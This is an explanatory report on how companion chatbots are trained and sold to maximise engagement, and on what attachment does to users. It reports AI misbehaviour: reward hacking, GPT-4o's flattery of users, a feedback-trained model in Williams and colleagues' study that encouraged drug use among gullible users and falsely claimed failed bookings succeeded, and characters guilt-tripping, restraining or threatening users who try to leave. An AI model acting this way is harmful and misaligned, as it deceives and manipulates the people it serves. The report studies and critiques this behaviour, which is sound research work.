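Meta built seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed eight more by the following spring. The table gives the A/B results for those eight. The win rate in the last column is how often the preference model favored the new version's reply over the old version's in conversations from real users. A dagger marks changes too small to distinguish from zero.

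| Version | Released | Breadth | Depth | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | −0.4%† | +3.5%† | 52.2% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | +1.7% | +1.4%† | 53.6% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | +0.1%† | −2.9% | **70.7%** |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | +2.1% | **+19.4%** | 58.8% |
| 14 | Feb 2025 | **+8.8%** | +11.2% | 68.1% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | +0.4%† | +5.0% | 55.7% |

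The appendix figures in Nie and colleagues' paper show that six of the eight versions improved both measures, only four of them clearly, although the paper says seven did. The gains are still large for a product with millions of users. Multiplying the depth figures together gives about 74% more messages per active user in seven months, but this assumes each gain lasted beyond its test week, which the A/B tests don't establish.

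Training also doesn't account for all of the gains. Version 9 could draw pictures on request, and version 10 sent them without being asked. The researchers call these unrequested pictures the main source of version 10's gain.

Some of the changes that came with higher engagement were welcome. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Engineers also fixed a fault that made characters answer in English when users wrote in Hindi. People who wanted a good partner for a story probably got one more often.

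#### Safeguards against over-optimization

Version 12 had the highest win rate of all, but its users sent fewer messages. Training had over-optimized the score, pushing it beyond the point where it still predicted engagement. The same version had won only 43.7% of comparisons in conversations with Meta's internal testers, which was a warning sign.

Meta now compares the two win rates and treats a wide gap as a warning sign. It aims for a win rate of about 60%, with a limit of 65%. It also keeps test conversations separate from training conversations, checks results with a second preference model, and watches for habits such as using emojis and writing overlong replies. These habits are hard to remove because a chatbot copies its own earlier messages. In one experiment, engineers hid all emojis from the reward model, but the chatbot's use of them still more than doubled.

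The 65% limit looks like a rule of thumb based on one failure. Nie and colleagues write that the later versions stayed within it, but their appendix lists version 14 at 68.1%, and that version had the best breadth result.

These safeguards keep the score close to real engagement, but they don't make it measure whether users benefit. Although Meta separately screens its models for unsafe content, none of the paper's measures would show whether people who sent 19% more messages were better off.

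### What chatbots learn from hearts and thumbs

Another Meta team did train a chatbot directly on a user signal. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team used the hearts that users can attach to replies from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. The team chose hearts partly because new users who gave them more often were more likely to still be active in their second week. Only about one reply in a thousand got a heart, but that was enough to train a reward model.

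The team trained three versions of the assistant with the same reward weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts (0, 0.1 and 0.3). In a live test, the 0.1 version received 9.7% more hearts than the zero version, and the 0.3 version received 28% more. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% for the 0.1 version and 16% for the 0.3 version.

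The last version also began saying goodbye at the wrong time, because people often give a heart to a friendly goodbye. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, and it sometimes repeated the farewell turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its designers didn't intend. Training on hearts produced a chatbot that ended conversations too soon, the opposite of what companion apps are usually accused of. Chai's reward model, by contrast, favored replies that kept people writing. So whether training on user behavior produces a clingy character depends a lot on which behavior the company chooses to reward.

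A better-known failure happened at OpenAI, which released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It called this an early assessment and hasn't shown how much the ratings contributed.

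Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model, but some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. The company had no test for flattery in its release process, so it had to weigh the testers' concerns against the favorable results, and it chose to release the update. It has since said that it will block releases over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good.

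OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it would help less with companion apps, because users who are too attached to leave may look satisfied for years.

### Training that singles out susceptible users

A/B tests measure averages, which can improve even while a few people are harmed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on feedback could cause this. They trained a small Llama model that had already been through safety training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated chatbot and trained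 it again.

In one scenario, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and rewarded it for agreeing. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging drug use. In another scenario, a user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. Within a few rounds, that chatbot was claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

The researchers then made the therapy scenario more realistic. Instead of every simulated user rewarding the chatbot for encouraging harm, only a small minority did, and the rest rewarded sound advice. Notes on each user hinted at their character, and those on the minority suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when this group was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

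Among 100 users, 98 reward sound advice and two reward encouragement. A chatbot that treats everyone the same pleases at most 98, but one that can tell the groups apart can please all 100, so training pushes it to find a difference. The result held even when the notes used other cues instead of calling users gullible. Companion apps store facts about their users that would give a real chatbot many such cues.

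The obvious remedies worked poorly. Williams and colleagues added standard safety examples until they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The chatbot scored better on standard tests but remained harmful in the therapy scenario. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some scenarios, but the booking chatbot stopped lying about its failures and started talking users out of their trips, which is harder to catch. When only 2% of users were susceptible, public tests for flattery and toxicity showed no difference between the trained chatbot and the original.

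The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers decided that some of them would reward harmful replies, and how reliably, and they concede that one of their scenarios is unrealistic. They did not run the experiment on real people, partly because that could be unethical. The results show that this kind of training can lead a model to single out a small group of users who reward harmful replies. It is unknown how many users of a companion app give such feedback.

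Later work comes close to answering the question but does not. Han and colleagues studied real users but broke down their results by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable the user was. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for differences between users in transcripts of 145 conversations donated by Replika and Character.AI users and 386 from an experiment in which 110 people talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. For each system, the study estimated how likely each kind of reply was when a user expressed distress, asked for help or stated a belief.

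GPT-4.1 tended to give advice, Replika asked questions and offered warmth, and Character.AI had no dominant style, probably because its users write the characters. GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions as the four weeks went on. It also asked fewer questions of users who were more depressed, anxious and lonely, and Replika gave more advice to users with a strong bond to it. Chu and colleagues call these comparisons between users exploratory, which is appropriate given that they had only 47 Replika conversations. A chatbot may also treat people differently because of its instructions, its memory or the way they write. The researchers point out that it is impossible to tell from transcripts what a company trained its model to do.

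### What companies have disclosed

Outsiders depend on what companies choose to publish to learn how engagement is used in training. The clearest statement from a company that earns its money from companion apps is MiniMax's technical post about its role-play model, which it developed from three years of work on Talkie and Xingye. MiniMax trains the model by reinforcement learning on signals such as how long users stay and when they ask for a different reply. It filters the signals for quality, and it stops training early because the model's replies soon become less varied.

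In a post, MiniMax treats session length as a "high-fidelity predictor of satisfaction", better than the number of messages, but gives no data for this. Its own test of role-play models checks whether replies contain "hooks" that invite an answer. MiniMax noticed that conversations drop off sharply after about 20 turns and concluded that long-term retention depends on a stable emotional connection. It writes: "We continuously deepen emotional bonds while providing new stimuli through exploration." The post doesn't report whether users' bonds deepened or whether users were glad of it.

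| Company and product | User signals | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| Chai | Writing back, not asking for a different reply, star ratings | Choosing among drafts |
| Meta, AI Studio characters | Writing back within ten minutes, thumbs-up | Choosing replies to train on |
| Meta, Meta AI | Hearts | Reinforcement learning, tested on live users |
| MiniMax, Talkie and Xingye | Time spent, requests for a different reply | Reinforcement learning |
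| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Reinforcement learning |

Much less information is available about Character.AI and Replika, whose methods Nie and colleagues call opaque. When a16z, a venture capital firm, explained its investment in Character.AI, it praised companies that build a "magical data feedback loop" from user engagement to the model. This statement expresses an investor's hope and doesn't establish how Character.AI trained its models. According to a secondhand summary on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the safety training of Character.AI's own models included reinforcement learning on user feedback. The company has since moved to open-source models, and it is unclear whether it trains those on its users' behavior. Since such methods are inexpensive and well known, it would be reasonable to suspect, though not to conclude, that companies that publish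 nothing use similar ones.

None of these accounts describes a model trained on revenue. Trying it would be technically simple, since engineers would only have to label a reply 1 if the user subscribed or bought something within a day and leave the rest of the process as it is. But it would be hard to tell which reply led to the payment, because a user may exchange hundreds of messages with a character before paying. Han and colleagues report that slow signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a single reply than hearts are, and a subscription renewal is slower still. An impulse purchase, such as a gift for the character in the middle of a conversation, would be easier to trace to the message that prompted it. The rarity of purchases alone wouldn't prevent this kind of training, since Meta was able to train on hearts with only one per thousand replies.

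Revenue could also affect the model without appearing in its training. A company might train several versions on engagement, run an A/B test and release the one that sells the most subscriptions. Over many rounds, this would favor chatbots that are good at selling. The published accounts of live tests report engagement, retention and users' ratings, but not sales. To find out whether sales influenced the choice, an investigator would need the company's internal records of why it released each version.

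## What the apps say and sell to keep users

Few companies publish how they train their chatbots, but anyone can open an account and see what a character says. Researchers have looked most closely at how characters respond to goodbyes. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School explains that a user who says goodbye reveals that they are about to leave. This gives the company a warning it wouldn't get if the user simply closed the app, and a company that earns money from engagement will be tempted to use that moment to delay them.

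### How characters answer a goodbye

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas and two colleagues first checked how often people say goodbye to chatbots. They searched old conversations for 60 expressions such as "goodbye" and "gtg" (got to go). At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a general chatbot that dates from 2008, and in about 12% of those with Flourish, a wellness companion. The share was also about 12% in conversations from an earlier experiment on loneliness. It rose above half in the longest conversations. Part of the rise is because a long conversation has more room for any given word, but people who have talked for a long time may also feel that they owe the chatbot a goodbye.

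The researchers then audited six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. In each test, GPT-4o exchanged four messages with a character and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics:

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
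| Implying that leaving hurts the character | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing the user for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Hinting at something the user will miss | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Describing physical restraint | The character grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going." | 13% |
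| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. PolyBuzz had the highest rate of manipulative replies, at 59%, followed by Talkie at 57%, Replika at 31%, Character.AI at 26.5% and Chai at 13.5%, while Flourish had none.

Published accounts of the overall rate differ. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), announcing a talk by De Freitas, gives it as "over one-third". Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, puts it at nearly 40%, and the original paper's discussion gives it as "nearly half". All three appear to come from the same count of 374 in 1,000 replies (37.4%), which excludes Flourish. With Flourish included, the rate is 31%.

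Whether 37% is alarming depends on what counts as manipulation. A friend might ask "Are you going somewhere?" without manipulating anyone. If only replies that claim hurt or describe restraining the user count, the rate is at most 13%. Most conversations also contain no goodbye. If people said goodbye on the five apps as often as they did in the older records, roughly 4% to 9% of conversations would include a reply of any of the six kinds.

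Role-play makes the apps harder to compare. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A jealous character who blocks the door when the user tries to leave may be following its creator's description. That explanation doesn't work for Replika, where the company creates the single companion. Nearly a third of Replika's replies used one of the tactics after four messages.

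### What the tactics do to people who want to leave

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers built a companion called Jessie on GPT-4 and had 1,161 American adults chat with it for 15 minutes. Each participant then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five tactics from the audit, and the participant could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the average activity after Jessie's reply.

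| Jessie's reply | Time | Messages | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | **98 seconds** | **3.60** | **17.4** |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Claiming hurt | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 9.9 |

The paper's best-known result, that manipulative farewells raise activity by up to 14 times, comes from the second row. Messages rose from 0.23 to 3.60, an increase of more than 14 times the starting figure. The multiple is so large because people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic gained only three or four short messages and 82 seconds.

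Participants also rated how they had felt reading Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the "one more thing". Anger helped explain the extra messages and words under all five tactics, but not the extra time. This is consistent with people sending a quick retort and then leaving. Guilt explained none of the effect.

Many people wrote back out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant answered a manipulative reply. When the chatbot, Jessie, claimed to be hurt, just over half of those participants answered courteously, and some kept reassuring it after repeating that they had to go. One participant whose arm Jessie had "grabbed" offered to talk again after 8 p.m.

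This politeness points to a weakness in the experiment's design, which can't separate the effect of manipulation from people's ordinary tendency to answer a question. The neutral farewell wished people a calm and peaceful day, which closes a conversation, while every tactic gave them something to answer. No group received a friendly reply that also invited an answer, such as "Good night! What are you doing tomorrow?"

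A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the neutral farewell with the "one more thing" teaser after conversations of either five or 15 minutes. The teaser worked equally well after both lengths. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale but left expected enjoyment at about 57. Evidently a teaser can keep people talking even if they have no bond with the character. The experiments don't show what the same message does to someone who has talked to a character every night for a year.

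The last experiment tested how the tactics might hurt a company. The researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange from a fictional app and asked, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The average answer was 46 out of 100 after a neutral farewell, 74 after physical restraint, 70 after a claim of hurt and 60 after pressure to answer. For "You're leaving already?" and the "one more thing", any increase over the neutral farewell could be explained by chance. The likelihood of complaining to other people followed the same pattern.

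The tactic that held people longest was also one of the two that put them off least. A company worried about losing customers would have good reason to drop the pleading and keep the cliffhangers. But people were reacting to a single exchange on a screen, and they might tire of the same teaser every night.

De Freitas told Karpas that people are not very good at noticing this kind of manipulation, though participants did rate the teaser as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. According to the more recent summary from the HBS AI Institute, curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive an intent to manipulate, so learning to recognize the trick may offer some protection.

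### Seeking comfort and feeling responsible

A plea such as "I need you" works differently from a teaser. According to De Freitas, it appeals to people's motives for comforting someone who seems distressed, which psychologists call caregiving. These are separate from the motives for seeking comfort when distressed, which underlie attachment. A favorite celebrity can comfort a fan but won't ask the fan to stay up because the celebrity feels lonely. A companion character can both give comfort and ask for it, which is why De Freitas thinks leaving one is doubly hard.

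Machines prompted people to care for them long before they could hold a conversation. Karpas recalls the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners knew the creature wasn't alive but looked after it anyway.

De Freitas predicts that users who feel responsible for a character will withdraw more from other people than users who get the same comfort but don't feel responsible, because they give the character care that would otherwise go to family and friends. Nobody has tested this prediction yet, but if it is correct, an app could reduce this withdrawal by removing the character's displays of distress while keeping the features that comfort people, such as constant availability.

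De Freitas cites the farewell experiments as direct evidence for this account, but they support it only weakly. The claim of hurt was the least effective of the five tactics, and guilt explained none of the extra messages. Guilt may require a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes with Jessie, so better evidence would come from people who consider themselves to be in such a relationship.

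Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun a romantic relationship with an AI between the ages of 18 and 25. The interviews lasted about an hour. Afterward, 13 of the participants spent up to a week choosing excerpts from their chat histories to match prompts such as a bedtime conversation, so the researchers could compare their memories with the chatbot's actual words.

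Several participants felt responsible for a character. A woman who used the Chinese app Maoxiang said she told her companion every morning that she loved him, but he kept asking whether she really did, no matter how often she swore it. She came to think that he might need company more than she did, because he could feel alive only while they were talking. When another participant complained that he was tired of studying, his AI partner said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it.

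*Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, quotes a user whose companion would interrupt cheerful conversations with lines like "Don't abandon me". Sometimes the user comforted her, and sometimes they pressed the button for a different reply and felt bad about erasing what she had said. A reward model like Chai's learns from whether users write back and whether they ask for a different reply. It would score the companion's line as a success when the user comforted her and as a failure when they asked for a different reply, but it could not record that the user disliked both experiences.

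In the worst case in Chen and Hiniker's study, a Character.AI user tried to end her relationship with a character after he had insulted her and told her what to wear. The character threatened to kill himself if she left. She said this scared her a lot, although she knew he wasn't real, and that she was afraid to try another AI relationship. Character.AI's maker ran the service that sent the threat, though it may not have intended such a reply. Another user had created the character, basing him on a book character with a mental illness.

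A user of BIMOBIMO, another companion app, said that when she and her AI boyfriend argued, he would block her and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages for the day, "and then you have to pay for more."

Chen and Hiniker call such practices relationship-based deceptive patterns. They define these as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest rather than their own. Hiniker and colleagues describe seven:

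- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- creating false intimacy
- endlessly coaxing them to continue
- asking them for care
- validating them excessively
- making them doubt their own judgment

For each pattern, they suggest how a company could profit, such as by selling gifts for a needy character or showing an ad before answering a follow-up question. Most of these are hypothetical. The argument that ran into a message limit is one of the few cases in which a user reported paying.

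The definition is useful because it covers more than goodbyes, but it is hard to apply to a single message, since a follow-up question may be coaxing or ordinary politeness. Some participants also valued what Chen and Hiniker count as manufactured intimacy. One paid $40 for a companion that claimed to share his experience of being autistic in a family that didn't understand, and he thought it was worth the money because it helped his mental health. When a Replika user said she wanted to go out and talk to people, the app agreed that she should, but added that she would always have her companion.

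Sixteen interviews can show that these things happen, but not how often. Some participants had posted about their relationships online, and people with dramatic stories may be more likely to post. Six of the 16 had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok rather than with a dedicated companion app, and it was ChatGPT that expressed worry about being dropped once its user's life improved.

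### Five apps, from sign-up to cancellation

Conversation is only part of what keeps people in an app. A dark pattern is an interface or message that steers users to act in the seller's interest and against their own. *Playing Games with My Heart*, an audit by researchers at Trinity College Dublin, counted dark patterns in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. The researchers chose these five from a list of more than 130 apps because they had the most users among those that focus on simulating relationships and let people customize their characters.

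In November 2025, one researcher followed a script to test each app in three rounds while recording the screen. In the first round, they signed up and created a character. In the second, they tried every free feature and menu. In the third, they bought a little in-app currency, subscribed, tried the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. They also returned after 4 and 25 hours to see what messages the app had sent. Two annotators independently reviewed the second and third rounds for each app, then met to merge their notes.

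Researchers recorded 276 dark patterns across the apps. In 87 cases the app hid, delayed or distorted information, and in 100 it skewed or restricted the user's choices. The other 89 fitted neither group. The count per app ranged from 50 for Nomi to 63 for Replika.

The total of 276 is less informative than the examples. More than half of the skewed choices involved presentation, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny X. Such buttons are common in apps of every kind, yet each counts as much as a misleading claim about what a subscription includes. An app with more screens also has more places for an annotator to find something to count.

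The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276, mostly over when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. They disagreed most about the patterns that fitted neither main group, including the features most distinctive of companion apps. They worked in pairs to miss as little as possible, so the low rate of disagreement doesn't mean that two people working separately would find the same patterns.

The audit covers only the experience of a new user with one set of preferences. It could not cover features that unlock after weeks of use or how a character treats a user who has grown attached to it. The apps may also have changed since.

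During the audit, the researchers told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Linky's asked, "Why would you do that?" Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel their chats. HiWaifu's character was slightly reproachful but ended up walking away. Paradot sent only a picture of the character with a blank expression.

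The researchers point out that these are single replies. Replika's question also resembles the survey many subscription services show departing customers, but people usually fill in such a survey without feeling that they are explaining themselves to a partner. The researchers also found that four of the apps, all except Nomi, gave unclear information about how to unsubscribe.

### How the apps sell

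All five apps use **in-app currency**, which users can spend on things like clothes for the character or extra AI-generated pictures. According to the audit, the currency obscures what people spend, and leftover coins give them a reason to come back. Suppose, for illustration, that 500 coins cost $4.99 and a jacket costs 350 coins. The buyer has to work out that the jacket costs about $3.50, and the remaining 150 coins won't buy another. Paradot also charged more for white skin tones for characters than for any others.

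Some of this currency is free. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users a daily reward the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts the reward on its subscription screen, so users see the offer again whenever they collect it. Linky and Paradot also give users currency for turning on notifications. Linky sent dozens a day, most of them suggestive, and users had to find at least four settings on two screens to stop them. Free coins save people money, but they also reward users for opening the app every day, whether or not they have anything to say to the character.

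The same three apps assign a level to the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise it, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". In Paradot, users earn "relationship points". Many games use levels because visible progress makes people want to continue, and some users probably enjoy them here for the same reason. Levels also discourage users from switching apps, because they would have to start again from the bottom. The researchers argue that scoring a relationship is hard to reconcile with claims that these apps help people practice real social interaction.

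Companies also charge for memories. Paradot told a new user that the character was forming memories, then showed a subscription offer when the user tapped to see them. Longer memory costs more to provide, so charging for it is reasonable, but the timing is a problem because the user learns the price only after becoming curious about what the character remembers. Remembered details matter a great deal to users, which makes this a good moment to sell. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants took her companion's recall of small things she had said days earlier as a sign that he really cared.

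A company can show the character on the payment screen, as Replika does, or have it respond warmly to a purchase. The annotators couldn't agree on whether a character thanking a user for a purchase counts as a dark pattern. Nobody objects when shop assistants thank customers, but a user who thinks of the character as a partner may think it is grateful for a gift.

Some prompts to pay have nothing to do with the relationship. The annotators found a paid chat model set as the default even though free ones were available. HiWaifu played an unskippable full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat.

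Linky also sells **random draws**. Users spend in-app currency to draw cards of varying rarity, a format known as gacha after Japanese machines that dispense toys in capsules. The app has a game center with slot-machine games too. Getting a particular card can cost far more than the price of a draw suggests. If, to use invented numbers again, a card has a 1% chance of appearing and each draw costs 50 cents, the average cost of getting it is $50. But 37% of players still won't have it after 100 draws, and one in ten of those who keep drawing until they get it will spend about $115 or more. The annotators noted the lack of any warning about the draws but disagreed about whether that omission was itself a dark pattern.

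These draws closely resemble loot boxes, the purchases with random contents that many video games sell. Users who love the character on a card could also have an emotional reason to keep drawing, but the audit didn't study who buys Linky's cards or why.

Talkie also sells card draws, and it resembles a game by design. In an article that KrASIA translated in 2024, a product manager at another technology firm called it "a companion game" rather than an AI app, and one of Talkie's own managers compared its appeal to that of games about raising a pet. Most of Talkie's revenue that year came from advertising and only about 5% from top-ups, although the article describes subscriptions and purchases of character features as its main sources of income. In-app purchases such as card draws therefore earned very little, despite their prominence in the app and in insiders' accounts of it.

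### Designed, learned or imitated

A manipulative message can get into an app in at least three ways. Someone at the company may have instructed the characters to discourage users from leaving. Training the chatbot to increase engagement may have favored messages that users answer. Or the chatbot may be imitating human writing, in which lovers and friends often ask each other to stay.

An app's screens are easier to explain than its conversations. Linky's subscription page shows a daily reward because someone put it there. *AI Companions* (2026), a policy brief from the AI Accountability Lab, the group behind the five-app audit, argues that using known dark patterns is enough to show that a designer meant to influence users, even though the effects are hard to confirm. This argument is persuasive for prices, buttons and rewards, but much less so for a sentence that a language model just wrote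 and no employee has read.

The evidence doesn't favor any one explanation for the conversations. Flourish's clean record shows that a company can build a companion that lets people leave, but it doesn't explain why the others behave differently. Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used the tactics, even though it has published its method of selecting replies that keep users writing. One might expect a higher rate if training on engagement were the main cause. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as a companion, so its anxious reply to the tired student suggests that a model can produce such lines without a companion company's training, though the student's own instructions or earlier messages may have encouraged it.

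*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* does not establish where the tactics come from or whether designers know how common they are. A company, or a researcher with its cooperation, could narrow down the cause by sending the same goodbyes to the original language model, to that model with the app's instructions added, and to the version trained on users' behavior. If pleading appeared only once the instructions were added, they would be the likely cause. If it appeared only in the version trained on users' behavior, that training would be. If the original model already pleaded, the pleading probably came from the text it had learned from or from its earlier general training.

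How much money the tactics bring in is just as uncertain, because none of these studies had sales data. The direct income from a longer goodbye must be tiny. At two cents of advertising an hour, roughly what Character.AI seems to have earned, the 82 seconds gained by the best tactic would bring in about a twentieth of a cent. The computing would cost about a tenth of a cent, so on those figures the company would lose money. The tactics could still be profitable if they made people more likely to renew, or if the extra messages used up a free allowance, as they did for the woman arguing with her AI boyfriend.

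## What attachment does to users

The farewell experiments lasted minutes, but researchers have to follow people for weeks or months, and ideally assign them chatbots at random, to find out whether attachment leaves them better or worse off. A handful of teams have done this. The largest trials gave people a general chatbot for a few minutes a day, so we can learn more from them about how attachment begins than about someone who has talked to one character every night for years.

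### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these trials, which the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran together. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. A personal prompt might ask what the participant was most grateful for.

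The random assignments made little difference. People who used a voice version ended up slightly less lonely than people who typed, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4, and slightly less dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 5. People assigned personal topics ended up a little lonelier than those who chose their own, but a little less dependent. Across the whole trial, participants became slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes.

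Fang and colleagues also found that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. This result seems to matter most for companion apps, but it is the least secure because participants chose how long to talk. It also falls outside the questions the researchers registered in advance, which OpenAI's parallel paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists as the effects of voice and of topic.

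Hardly anyone in the trial was a heavy user. Participants used ChatGPT for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the study required for their $100 payment, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. Character.AI's chief executive said that app's users averaged 120 minutes a day. Most participants had never tried a companion app. Those with experience of one were more dependent on ChatGPT at the end of the month than the rest. Either using the apps had made them more prone to dependence, or people already prone to it had sought the apps out.

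### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing what companion apps sell. The researchers took Meta's Llama 3.1 and added a fixed set of numbers to its internal calculations, a technique called steering. Changing the size of the addition made the chatbot more or less "relationship-seeking". At a setting of +1, it was chatty, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a keen interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal.

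The study randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census, to one of five chatbot settings. Participants talked to the chatbot about either personal matters or government policy for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished. The table compares the warm settings (above zero) with the cold ones (below zero).

| Outcome | Difference, warm minus cold |
|---|---|
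| How engaging the chatbot was, first session | +11 points out of 100 |
| How engaging it was, 20th session | +4 points |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05) |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10) |

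Over the month, people came to like the warm chatbot less and the cold one more. Sadness at parting, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, increased, and it increased faster with the warm versions. Neither kind of health improved. The margins of error are narrow enough to rule out a large average effect of warmth in either direction.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as wanting something more while liking it less, a pattern also found in addiction. But the change could also be harmless, since excitement fades in a good marriage while the bond deepens. The researchers respond that participants also felt less understood as the weeks went on, which shouldn't happen in a deepening relationship. That is a reasonable answer, but most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when some sadness would be normal because participants were about to lose the chatbot.

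One study classifies 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that their sadness at parting rose while their liking fell. The pattern was nearly as common with the cold chatbot as with the warm one, at roughly 21% against 25%. That is one additional case for every 23 people given the warm version instead of the cold one. Among people who also discussed personal matters, it was one additional case for every 11. These are trends in people's ratings over a month, not diagnoses.

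Two other results suggest that companies may not be able to increase attachment at will. Attachment peaked when the chatbot's effusiveness was at about half strength, and the most effusive version put people off. Giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations had little effect on most outcomes, although participants clearly noticed that it remembered them. A month of short chats may give a chatbot little worth remembering, which could explain why a feature that companies charge extra for had so little effect.

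People who discussed personal matters with the chatbot for a month finished with marginally worse emotional health than people who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with a separate group of 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once, the policy group had improved and the personal group had stayed the same. So discussing personal matters probably did no damage, though it may have taken time from something more useful. This second comparison is weaker because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to talk once or for a month.

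### Who has benefited

Experiments that measure loneliness right after a chat show clear relief. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and three colleagues had people talk to an AI companion every day for a week. Loneliness fell after every session, by more than participants had expected, and on four of the seven days it was clearly lower than in a control group. They also report that in single sessions, a companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger and better than watching YouTube. People apparently benefited because they felt heard.

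The relief did not build up over the week, but a lonely person may still be glad of a better evening. Relief that wears off by the next day also gives people a reason to return, and a subscription company will profit from that whether or not it intends to.

The best evidence of lasting benefit comes from Flourish, the wellness companion that used no manipulative tactics in the farewell audit. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), which De Freitas co-wrote, reports a six-week randomized trial among students at several institutions. Loneliness fell in both groups over the semester, but it fell faster among students with the app, who used it about three and a half days a week. Their general well-being improved too. The control group got no app, so some of the gain may come from taking part in something students expected to help. Flourish also prompts users to do things with other people,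 such as thanking a friend, and the researchers suspect that this contributed to the result. If they are right, the trial supports apps that encourage users to spend time with other people, which fits poorly with a business whose ad revenue depends on how long users stay in the app.

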